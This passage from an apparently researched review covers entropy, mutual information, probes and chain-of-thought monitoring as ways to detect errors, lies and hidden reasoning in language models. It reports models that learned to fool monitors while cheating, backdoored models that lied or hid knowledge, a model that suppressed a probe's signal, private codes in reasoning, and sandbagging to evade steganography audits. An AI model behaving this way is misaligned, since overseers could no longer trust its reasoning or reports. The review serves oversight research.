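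An ordinary MDL description of the 256 outputs would be "always TRUE", which is very short but leaves out the circuit. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and measures how well an explanation accounts for its behaviour. It still depends on a code, because counting 1 bit for the last gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. For a trained network, the odds depend on how training shaped it. ARC therefore expects to need to build explanations alongside training.

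Surprise accounting also allows for networks that memorize. If a network has stored many unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with lower total surprise than a table of them, and ARC would then accept the table. The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe is different because someone invented it without looking inside the network.

ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC's work in 2025 centred on beating random sampling, which means using a network's internal structure to estimate something about its outputs more accurately than by running it on random inputs. The test cases in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) are networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network, but for practical purposes it compares the error of its estimates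 with that of sampling using the same amount of computation. Of the three networks that *AlgZoo* examines in detail, ARC fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

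## Entropy as a sign of error or lying

Probes and decompositions need a network's activations or weights, but most people who rely on a language model can only send it prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the probability of each token. They can still measure how much its answers vary. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer every time, while one that hasn't probably won't, so researchers use high entropy in a model's answers as a sign of error. Some hope similar measures can also detect lies.

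### Entropy over meanings

A model that is sure of an answer may still phrase it in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Entropy over exact wording would count these as different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calculating entropy over meanings, in three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
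2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The standard version adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text, and it performed about as well.

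Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and the answers split 5, 3 and 2 among three years. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers give the same year, the semantic entropy is 0, even if that year is wrong.

The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes gave the exact date, 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Ten samples will also miss an answer with a 5% probability about 60% of the time, so entropy calculated from the counts tends to be too low. *SENECA* (2026) tests a correction for the probability of the missed answers.

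### The errors it was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D.

The tests of semantic entropy covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school mathematics, and used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that are now several generations old. The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wording and 0.70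 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Semantic entropy also needed no labelled examples of errors.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly left out errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data, systematic reasoning failures, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. Consistent errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time.

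Inviting a model to admit ignorance makes the remaining errors harder to catch. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rephrasing a question or changing the instructions ever produced the right answer. It uses "confabulation" for confident errors that survive all such changes, which is almost the opposite of the word's meaning in the 2024 paper, although Yarin Gal is an author of both. These persistent errors made up 36% of wrong answers when the instructions asked only for an answer. The share fell to 4% when some prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", because most of the errors became admissions of uncertainty. The proportion of persistent errors missed by seven uncertainty-based detectors rose from 34% to 50% when the invitation was added, though results varied widely between detectors. On average, the detectors gave their highest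 scores to answers that already expressed doubt, which users least need to be warned about.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

Entropy can also be high when a model knows the answer. If someone asks for one of the moons of Mars, both Phobos and Deimos are correct, so the model's answers may vary. Researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for variation that comes from the question and "epistemic uncertainty" for variation that comes from the model's ignorance. Semantic entropy combines the two. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about a question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure tested.

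Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues use mutual information to separate ignorance from ambiguity in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They ask the model a question, add its answer to the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. If the model has learned the subject, the first answer should have little effect on the second. If it hasn't, it may repeat the answer in the prompt.

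Suppose a model names Phobos half the time and Deimos half the time, regardless of which one the prompt mentions. Its answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information between the first and second answers, I(Y₁; Y₂), is 0. Now suppose that on another question the model guesses between two names, and 90% of the time it repeats the one in the prompt. The entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

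A short calculation connects this number to error. Let p be the true distribution of correct answers, and assume that under p one answer has no effect on the next. Let q be the model's joint distribution over the two answers, with q₁ and q₂ the distributions of each answer alone. Then

KL(q‖p × p) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + KL(q₁‖p) + KL(q₂‖p)

The last two terms cannot be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. But the independence assumption can fail. A model that knows both moons might deliberately name the one the prompt doesn't mention, which would give up to 1 bit of mutual information that doesn't reflect ignorance.

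Low mutual information guarantees nothing, because the bound works in only one direction. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the first answer, so a model that always repeats the same falsehood scores 0 on this test too.

Later work applies mutual information to other pairs of variables. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) starts from the mutual information between the next token and the model's parameters, which measures how much different plausible versions of the model would disagree. This measure would also miss a misconception that every version had learned, because the versions would agree. Training normally produces only one version, so the paper develops substitutes that need only one run of the model. *UProp* (2025) estimates the mutual information between an AI agent's successive decisions to track how uncertainty at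 one step affects the next.

High mutual information can also be a good sign. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) discusses a method that chooses the prompt template with the highest mutual information between the question and the model's answer. Here, a high value means the answers depend on what the user asked.

### Why a liar and a mistaken model can score the same

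Imagine two models that say Sydney is the capital of Australia. One learned this from bad data. The other learned that the capital is Canberra, but its developers trained it to say Sydney. When asked for the capital, both assign "Sydney" a probability of 98% and spread the other 2% over the same alternatives.

Any detector that reads only the output distribution P calculates a score f(P), which is the same for both models because P is the same. Taking more samples, grouping them better or reading the exact token probabilities does not help. If Z is the model that produced the outputs, and the outputs have the same distribution for either value of Z, then I(Z; outputs) = 0. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on the outputs can recover information about Z.

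Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove related results for a supervisor who sees only the text of a reply. For example, a model might be asked what a study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. An honest model should report the conclusions if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question will behave the same way in both cases, so it cannot be reliably honest in both. Retrieving documents could give the model the information it needs, but a supervisor who lacks the resources to check the reply would still reward a plausible made-up answer equally whether or not the study exists. Adding more judges does not help if each one sees only what the previous judge passes on.

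Mason and Anand propose that developers also publish the entropy of each token. This gives the supervisor more information than the text of one reply, but entropy is calculated from the output distribution, so the supervisor cannot use it to tell apart the two models that output "Sydney".

One good reply to the limiting argument is that two models can match on one question and differ on others. A liar might answer differently from a mistaken model when someone asks where Australia's parliament meets, or whether its last answer was true. But a liar could keep its story consistent for every possible prompt, and then no conversation would expose it. Its activations still might, because networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. The argument therefore rules out some detectors in principle. It is an empirical question whether real liars and mistaken models produce similar outputs,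 and whether follow-up questions or probes can tell them apart.

### Evidence on confident falsehoods

Mason and Anand asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions with known answers and 100 that had no answer, such as questions about people and diseases that don't exist. Entropy per token had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for response length. The pattern reversed for citations, where entropy was lower for invented references than for real ones. The citation result contradicts their reason for thinking entropy is hard to fake, which is that ordinary training does not let a model be confident while producing wrong tokens.

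Misconceptions are another hard case for entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that include many common misconceptions. Probes on the activations of 11 models had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97 and did far better than semantic entropy. On standard question answering, the two approaches performed about equally well.

The comparison favours the probes because Cho and colleagues trained them on labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, while semantic entropy needs no training. Probes trained on one dataset and applied to another had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Cho and colleagues also applied the probes to answers supplied by the dataset, not answers that the models wrote. The result shows that activations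 can contain information about correctness that semantic entropy misses, but it doesn't provide a ready-made detector.

In long answers, one falsehood can also make the next one easier to predict. A model that has invented a person's birthplace may then name a school there with little uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used web searches to check the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17 nats. There were 10,900 of these follow-on fabrications, compared with 2,858 first ones.

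The number of fabrications a detector would miss also depends on the scores of true claims. Chakrabarti explains the pattern by measuring how far each model's predictions differ from a stronger model's. The stronger model can also be wrong, so this difference doesn't directly measure error. The entropy comparison doesn't rely on this difference, because web searches determined which claims were unsupported.

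Probes that detect a mistake from a model's internal state can also fail to predict whether its final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted mistakes into earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Probes on five model variants detected the altered steps with an AUC above 0.98, while no reported entropy or probability measure exceeded 0.70. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the mistake would lead to a wrong final answer.

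### Evidence on lying

Researchers in this area usually define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. High entropy would be useful evidence of lying if models were less certain of their words when they lied. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) found no such general pattern. Instructions to lie affected token probabilities differently in different models.

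Simply asking worked better in some cases. Asad and colleagues had models rate how likely their own answers were to be true. On two benchmarks that put models under pressure without telling them to lie, low ratings from Qwen3-32B identified deceptive answers with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86. For a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 0.72 and 0.83. Average token probability did worse for both. (Another language model, which read the reasoning and the answers, decided which answers counted as deceptive.)

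Mason and Anand found the opposite pattern on their questions, where models reported more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The difference may be that Asad and colleagues' models often had stored the facts they misrepresented, whereas a model asked about an invented disease has no stored fact that contradicts its answer.

Self-ratings also failed for some models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. One version of Qwen2.5-72B answers yes-or-no questions wrongly when the prompt contains a female name. On average, it rated these false answers as 87% likely to be true. Ratings and token probabilities both had AUCs close to 0.5, which is close to chance. The model may have come to believe the false answers, or training may have taught it to rate lies highly. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

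In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to create lies with better evidence of what the model believed. They compared prompted lying with trained lying. For prompted lying, they took trivia questions that a model could answer and added either one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. For trained lying, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to produce 13 models with hidden behaviours. One type acts as if the user is female, and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

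The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
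| Log-probabilities of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the model answers. It tests the idea that follow-up questions can expose a liar, and on trained lying it did no better than guessing. For all three detectors, AUC fell less than balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The two probes still ranked lies higher fairly often, but the threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers well.

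Training does not fully explain the fall. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same lies about the user's gender, the first and third detectors were already close to chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The probe on "did you lie?" reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training probably explains its decline.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lying, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though weaker signals may still help an auditor who has other evidence.

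A narrower task is to tell whether a model is hiding an answer or doesn't know it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses activations to find which option in a multiple-choice question a model recognizes as correct. One test used a model that hides its knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. Output signals distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.85, activations with 0.89, and the two together with 0.93. Output signals worked well in this test because the model gave its false answers with low confidence. Dingeto reports that when a model hides its knowledge confidently, detection from outputs falls towards chance, but detection from activations still works.

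That advantage disappeared when Dingeto trained a model to suppress the internal signal. The probe then recognized hidden answers no better than answers the model had never learned, although the model could still answer correctly when given its trigger.

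## Mutual information between written reasoning and the answer

The best detector of the lies that Cooney and colleagues trained into models was a language model that read the lying model's reasoning. Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring helps only if the reasoning reveals something about what the model does next. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to work out how much monitoring can help.

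### What the reasoning can reveal

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property the monitor looks for. In a coding task, Y might be whether the program hard-codes the answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. Anwar and colleagues assume that the model generates Z from X, then O from X and Z, and that Y depends only on X and O.

The monitor already has the prompt, so what matters is I(Y; Z | X), the information that the reasoning adds about the property. There are two ways to add up what Z reveals about O and Y together:

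I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X) = I(O; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | O, X)

The last term is zero, because someone who has the prompt and the output learns nothing more about Y from the reasoning. That leaves

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Suppose that on one prompt a model hard-codes the answers half the time and, independently, writes its comments in French half the time. If the reasoning mentions only the choice of language, it carries 1 bit about the output, but that bit is entirely in the last term and doesn't help a monitor detect hard-coding. If the reasoning mentions only the hard-coding, the whole bit is about Y. Monitoring therefore requires some dependence between reasoning and output, but that dependence isn't sufficient.

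To limit the gain in accuracy, Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal monitor that reads X and Z with an ideal monitor that reads only X. Each names the most probable value of Y. Reading Z changes the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality says that the changes add up to at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The average of this divergence is I(Y; Z | X), so

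gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with information in nats. At 0.01 nats, the reasoning can add at most 14 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so from there up it rules nothing out.

The actual gain in the monitor's accuracy can be far below the bound. Suppose a model hard-codes 20% of the time, and its reasoning changes the probability of hard-coding to 10% or 30%, equally often. The mutual information is then 0.032 nats, and the bound allows a gain of up to 25 percentage points. But the monitor's best guess is "no hard-coding" in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

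High accuracy also requires a minimum amount of information about Y. If Y has two equally likely values given the prompt, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

The ideal prompt-only monitor's predictions already account for how the model behaves on each prompt. If a model always hard-codes the answers and always admits it in its reasoning, that monitor can predict the hard-coding without the reasoning, so I(Y; Z | X) is zero. A real monitor lacks this information about the model, so it needs the admission. For a similar reason, a model can depend on its reasoning even when the mutual information is zero. A model that has to write out a long multiplication, and always gets it right, gives the same answer every time for a given prompt, so I(O; Z | X) is zero. This contradicts Anwar and colleagues' statement that I(O; Z | X)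 must be positive if a task requires reasoning.

### What real monitors lose

A practical monitor has to predict the output from the reasoning and then judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call the errors in these two tasks the information gap and the elicitation error. The information gap is the average KL divergence from the model's true distribution of outputs, given X and Z, to the monitor's prediction. The elicitation error is the average divergence from the correct judgement of an output to the monitor's judgement. Compared with an ideal monitor,

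loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If each error is 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 28 points.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models. A monitor makes this error when it interprets the reasoning correctly but accepts a plausible excuse for bad code. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can detect dangerous behaviour from it. The information gap matters more when the reasoning has a private meaning. Using the model as its own monitor removes that gap, since it predicts its own outputs exactly, but doesn't reduce the elicitation error, which could be large if the model has a reason to protect itself.

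In this framework, an ideal monitor that reads the output always does at least as well as one that reads the reasoning, because Y depends only on the output and the prompt. A real monitor may still do better with the reasoning, because the reasoning can contain more usable information. A plan to return the two expected values is much easier to recognize when written in a sentence than when implemented inside a long program. The output can be more useful for details the model settles late. The reasoning might describe a correct recursive algorithm, while a choice made only in the code determines whether the program crashes.

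### Mutual information as a training reward

Since I(O; Z | X) depends on how the model writes, training can change it. Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding it directly, which requires no labels for good or bad behaviour. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The score for output o with its own reasoning z is

ln P(o | z, x) − ln(average of P(o | zₖ, x) over all 16 chains)

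If an output's own reasoning gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 15 chains each give it 0.1, the score is 1.72 nats. If all 16 chains give it 0.8, the score is 0. The researchers divide the score by the output's length, rescale it and cap it before adding it to the other rewards.

They tested this in three environments that reward cheating. In the coding task, the model is rewarded for passing two visible tests, while a third stays hidden. In the mathematics task, any negative number counts as correct, and the instructions include a hint about this. In the third, the model translates mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean and is rewarded for any translation that compiles, even one with no content. The models and the monitor were all 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output.

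Some runs also rewarded the model when the monitor judged that it had not cheated, which creates an incentive to mislead the monitor. As a best case, an "oracle" reward used true labels to favour reasoning that led the monitor to the correct judgement. Each cell gives the monitor's final accuracy, then the share of outputs that involved cheating.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
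| Task only | 92% / 96% | 32% / 99% | 16% / 85% |
| Task + monitor | 28% / 72% | 6% / 97% | 1% / 98% |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 89% / 12% | 94% / 1% | 51% / 26% |
| Task + monitor + oracle | 94% / 5% | 94% / 1% | 81% / 6% |

Rewarding the model for looking innocent to the monitor taught it to cheat while writing reasoning that seemed legitimate. More surprisingly, this also happened in mathematics and Lean when the monitor wasn't used in training. The model wrote what looked like an honest attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the loophole.

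The mutual information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three environments, but mathematics accuracy was lower, at 19% compared with 24% for a model trained on the true goal. A second model, Gemma-4-12B, showed a similar reduction in Lean, where its cheating rate was 18% with the mutual information reward and 98% with the monitor reward alone.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the reasoning became more revealing, since the monitor scored well in these runs largely because there was less cheating to detect. When only 12% of programs cheat, a monitor that labels every program innocent is right about 88% of the time, and the real monitor scored 89%. In mathematics and Lean, labeling everything innocent would have been more accurate than the real monitor, at about 99% and 74% respectively.

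Anwar and colleagues also had another language model rate, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning covers the steps to the answer. In coding, coverage rose from 1.67 with the monitor reward alone to 2.60 with the mutual information reward, and in Lean it rose from 0.97 to 2.47. This is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because in mathematics the reasoning that fooled the monitor 94% of the time scored 3.27, almost the same as the 3.33 with the mutual information reward.

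### How well the number tracks monitoring

In coding and mathematics, mutual information and monitor accuracy fell together as models learned to mislead the monitor. Their rank correlation over the course of training was 0.93 in coding and 0.87 in mathematics. In Lean, under the same rewards, it was −0.10. In the final Lean results, models trained on the task alone and models trained on the true goal had the same mutual information estimate, 0.019, but the monitor was right 16% of the time about the first group and 79% about the second.

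The coding runs had the opposite mismatch with the task reward alone: the estimate was only 0.002, the lowest of any coding run, but the monitor was 92% accurate. Mutual information misses cases like this, where the model cheated almost every time and often said so.

The estimator is a form of InfoNCE, so with 16 chains it cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, before the division by length. Its average should never be negative if the outputs are scored with the distribution that produced them, but the reported averages for mathematics go as low as −0.16. Dividing by length might explain this, as might sampling the outputs at one temperature and scoring them at another. Either way, the numbers work better as a training signal than as measurements in nats, and they are unsuitable for the square-root bound.

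There is also a theoretical guarantee, but it relies on the strong assumption that training only adds content to the reasoning. If that holds and the added content raises I(O; Z | X), an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property of the output and gets better at predicting at least one, though that property may be just the language of the comments. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that real training can also delete content.

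### Copying the answer into the reasoning

A model could raise the score by writing its full output in its reasoning before giving it. I(O; Z | X) would then equal H(O | X), its maximum, because the monitor could read the output from the reasoning. This might still help a monitor that sees only the reasoning, but it would not show how the model reached its answer.

In coding, no reasoning trace contained the complete output. In mathematics, 76% did, compared with 84% for models trained on the true goal. Both shares are high because people and models state a result at the end of a derivation. Lean was the exception. The share there rose from 0% to 53%, and Anwar and colleagues think the model was drafting. The copied text typically began a little over halfway through the reasoning, and the model sometimes later corrected it. Deleting all copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less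 than 2 points in every environment.

Small models may not have found a way to exploit the reward, so the researchers ran a stress test by training GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on difficult science questions. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimator and its weaknesses.

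| Prompt | Mutual information estimate | Reasoning with at least two copies of the answer | Openly gaming the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Told what the evaluator rewards | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Told how the estimator works | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the estimate. It seems rare if gaming means stating the intention, but the claim that it made no meaningful difference is less convincing. Under the standard prompt, training on the task alone gave an estimate of 0.039, and the mutual information reward added 0.012. Telling the model what the evaluator rewards added another 0.013. Without a task-only run under the prompt that gives the model this information, it's hard to say how much of the increase came from copying. The reward is harder to exploit when the other 15 chains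 predict the same answer anyway, because repeating that answer then adds little reward.

The same feature gives a model an incentive to vary its answers from one chain to another, even when a question has one right answer. A model that always finds that answer gets no reward, because every chain predicts the output equally well. The researchers looked for artificial variety in the stress test and found no sign of it.

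### Properties that are not in the output

The derivation assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. This suits a question such as whether a program cheats, but often the concern is why a model did something. Of the two models that call Sydney the capital of Australia, one is mistaken and the other is lying. If both always give that answer, I(O; Z | X) is zero. But if an auditor tests one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and only the liar's reasoning mentions the lie, then Z reveals which model it is. If Y is which model was tested, I(Y; Z | O, X) is 1 bit, although the derivation set it to zero. The reasoning can therefore provide information about Y even when it is independent of the output given the prompt.

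Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguish between questions about the outcome, the process, and what influenced the answer. They studied the last of these, using medical diagnosis. According to an earlier argument, monitoring fails mainly when a model's answer is fixed before it writes the reasoning, which then serves as a justification. They therefore kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

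They then removed one fact from the patient's record and sampled the model's reasoning a thousand times with and without it. If p₁ is the chance of the correct diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the chance without it, the fact must have influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For example, if p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, the fact influenced at least 20% of them. For Qwen3-8B on thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, though the written reasoning almost never presented either as a reason.

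The facts seem to have influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, although the reasoning did not state them as reasons. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead needed its reasoning for other parts of the problem and added the influence of the patient's sex at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The facts were harmless and the models fairly small, and they expect monitoring to work better for behaviour that takes many consecutive steps of thought.

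Reading a model's reasoning still reveals a lot that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight models that had followed misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

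### When only some readers can use the information

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a reader can understand the reasoning. In an arithmetic experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for finding the right answer while the monitor predicted a wrong one. They repeated the training five times with the mutual information reward added. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out its steps clearly. In another, it wrote reasoning that the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information estimate of any run, although the model became much worse at arithmetic.

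The reward could not discourage a private code because it uses the model's own probabilities, and such a code is perfectly informative to a model that can decode it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, but leave this for later work.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between readers directly in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. They compare two readers because the usual way to detect it, comparing a suspicious text with text known to be innocent, would require a collection of reasoning known to be innocent, which nobody has. The receiver may share a hidden code with the text's author, and for a chain of thought it is normally the same model as the author. The sentinel is a trusted model of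 similar ability that does not know the code.

Both readers do a task with known answers, with and without the reasoning. The usable information for each is the improvement in its best achievable score, which can be plain accuracy instead of the log-probabilities that Xu and colleagues used. Then

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

If the reasoning raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the receiver gains 30 points more than the sentinel. Dividing that difference by the receiver's 40-point gain gives 0.75, the share of the benefit that the sentinel can't get.

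Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained models to keep track of coin flips using a private vocabulary. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had never learned the vocabulary and about 0 when the sentinel and receiver were the same model. Giving the sentinel more time to think reduced the gap because it worked out some of the words. They also tested a model whose summaries of loan applications signalled the right decision through their tone. Any capable reader could pick up this indirect signal, so the sentinel and the receiver both reached 88% accuracy and there was no positive gap.

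To measure the gap, an auditor must be able to replay the same reasoning to both readers and test their responses safely. The hidden content must also make a difference on the chosen task during the test. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some hidden content would leave no gap on any of them. Content that is useless during the test can also become useful later, when the receiver learns a fact that the test left out.

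The choice of sentinel matters just as much. A weak sentinel can produce a positive gap where nothing is hidden, because it can't follow reasoning that a better reader could. It can also produce a negative gap if it needs the reasoning more than the receiver does. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites related evidence from ordinary monitoring, where how much the reasoning helped predict whether an answer was correct changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether it saw the prompt. If a positive gap persists across several strong sentinels, hidden content is a more likely explanation.

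Both scores are supposed to be the best each reader can achieve, but researchers get them by prompting. A poor prompt exaggerates the gap if it is given to the sentinel and hides the gap if it is given to the receiver. The receiver could also hide the gap by doing badly on purpose. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the sentinel's score, so Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the auditor keep its choice of sentinel secret or use several at once.

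## Description length and guarantees of generalization

Monitors, probes and entropy scores examine a model on particular inputs, which are a tiny fraction of those it will receive in use. Description length can provide a guarantee about the rest. If a model fits a lot of data and has a short enough description, it will probably do almost as well on new data from the same source. The guarantee is an upper limit on the generalization gap, which is the difference between training error and error on new data.

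### The Occam bound

Suppose there are n independent training examples and the error on each is between 0 and 1. For a single model chosen before anyone has seen the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low:

P(true error − training error > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Training chooses a model after seeing the data, though, and from a huge number of candidates, some of which may fit by luck. To allow for this, fix a code for models in advance, in which model h takes K(h) bits. Then accept a total failure probability of δ, and give each model a share of δ × 2^(−K(h)). By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

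generalization gap ≤ √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Since this holds for all the models at once, it doesn't matter how training found the one it chose.

With 10 million examples and δ = 1%, a model that takes 1 million bits has a gap of at most 0.19. For a model of 1 billion bits, the formula gives 5.9, which researchers call a vacuous bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the model takes less than about 0.03 bits per training example.

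The bound is tighter for a model that makes no training errors. A model with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), so by the same argument the true error is at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For 1 million bits and 10 million examples, that is about 0.07.

A model that has memorized 10 million coin tosses is a useful test of the square-root formula. The model takes about 10 million bits to describe, and for that length the formula allows a gap of up to 0.59 between the training and test error rates. The actual gap is 0.5, because the model makes no errors on the training data and is wrong on half of new tosses.

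The code must be chosen before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could assign a one-bit codeword to any trained model and falsely claim to have proved that its generalization gap is below 0.001.

### From one model to a distribution of models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the Occam bound in three steps.

1. Replace the code with a prior, a probability distribution P over models. A code of K bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−K), so K ln 2 becomes ln(1/P(h)).
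2. Let training produce a distribution Q over models instead of a single one. For example, Q might be the trained weights plus a little random noise.
3. Charge only for the difference between Q and P. If 1,024 models are equally likely under P, naming one takes 10 bits. If 64 of them are equally good and any will do, it takes only 4 bits to narrow the choice to those 64. In general the cost is KL(Q‖P).

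With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap for models drawn from Q is then at most

√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

in the form that *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives. Trained networks often tolerate noise in their weights, so Q can be broad and the cost low. In return, the guarantee covers the average over Q and not any particular model.

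### How the bounds became informative

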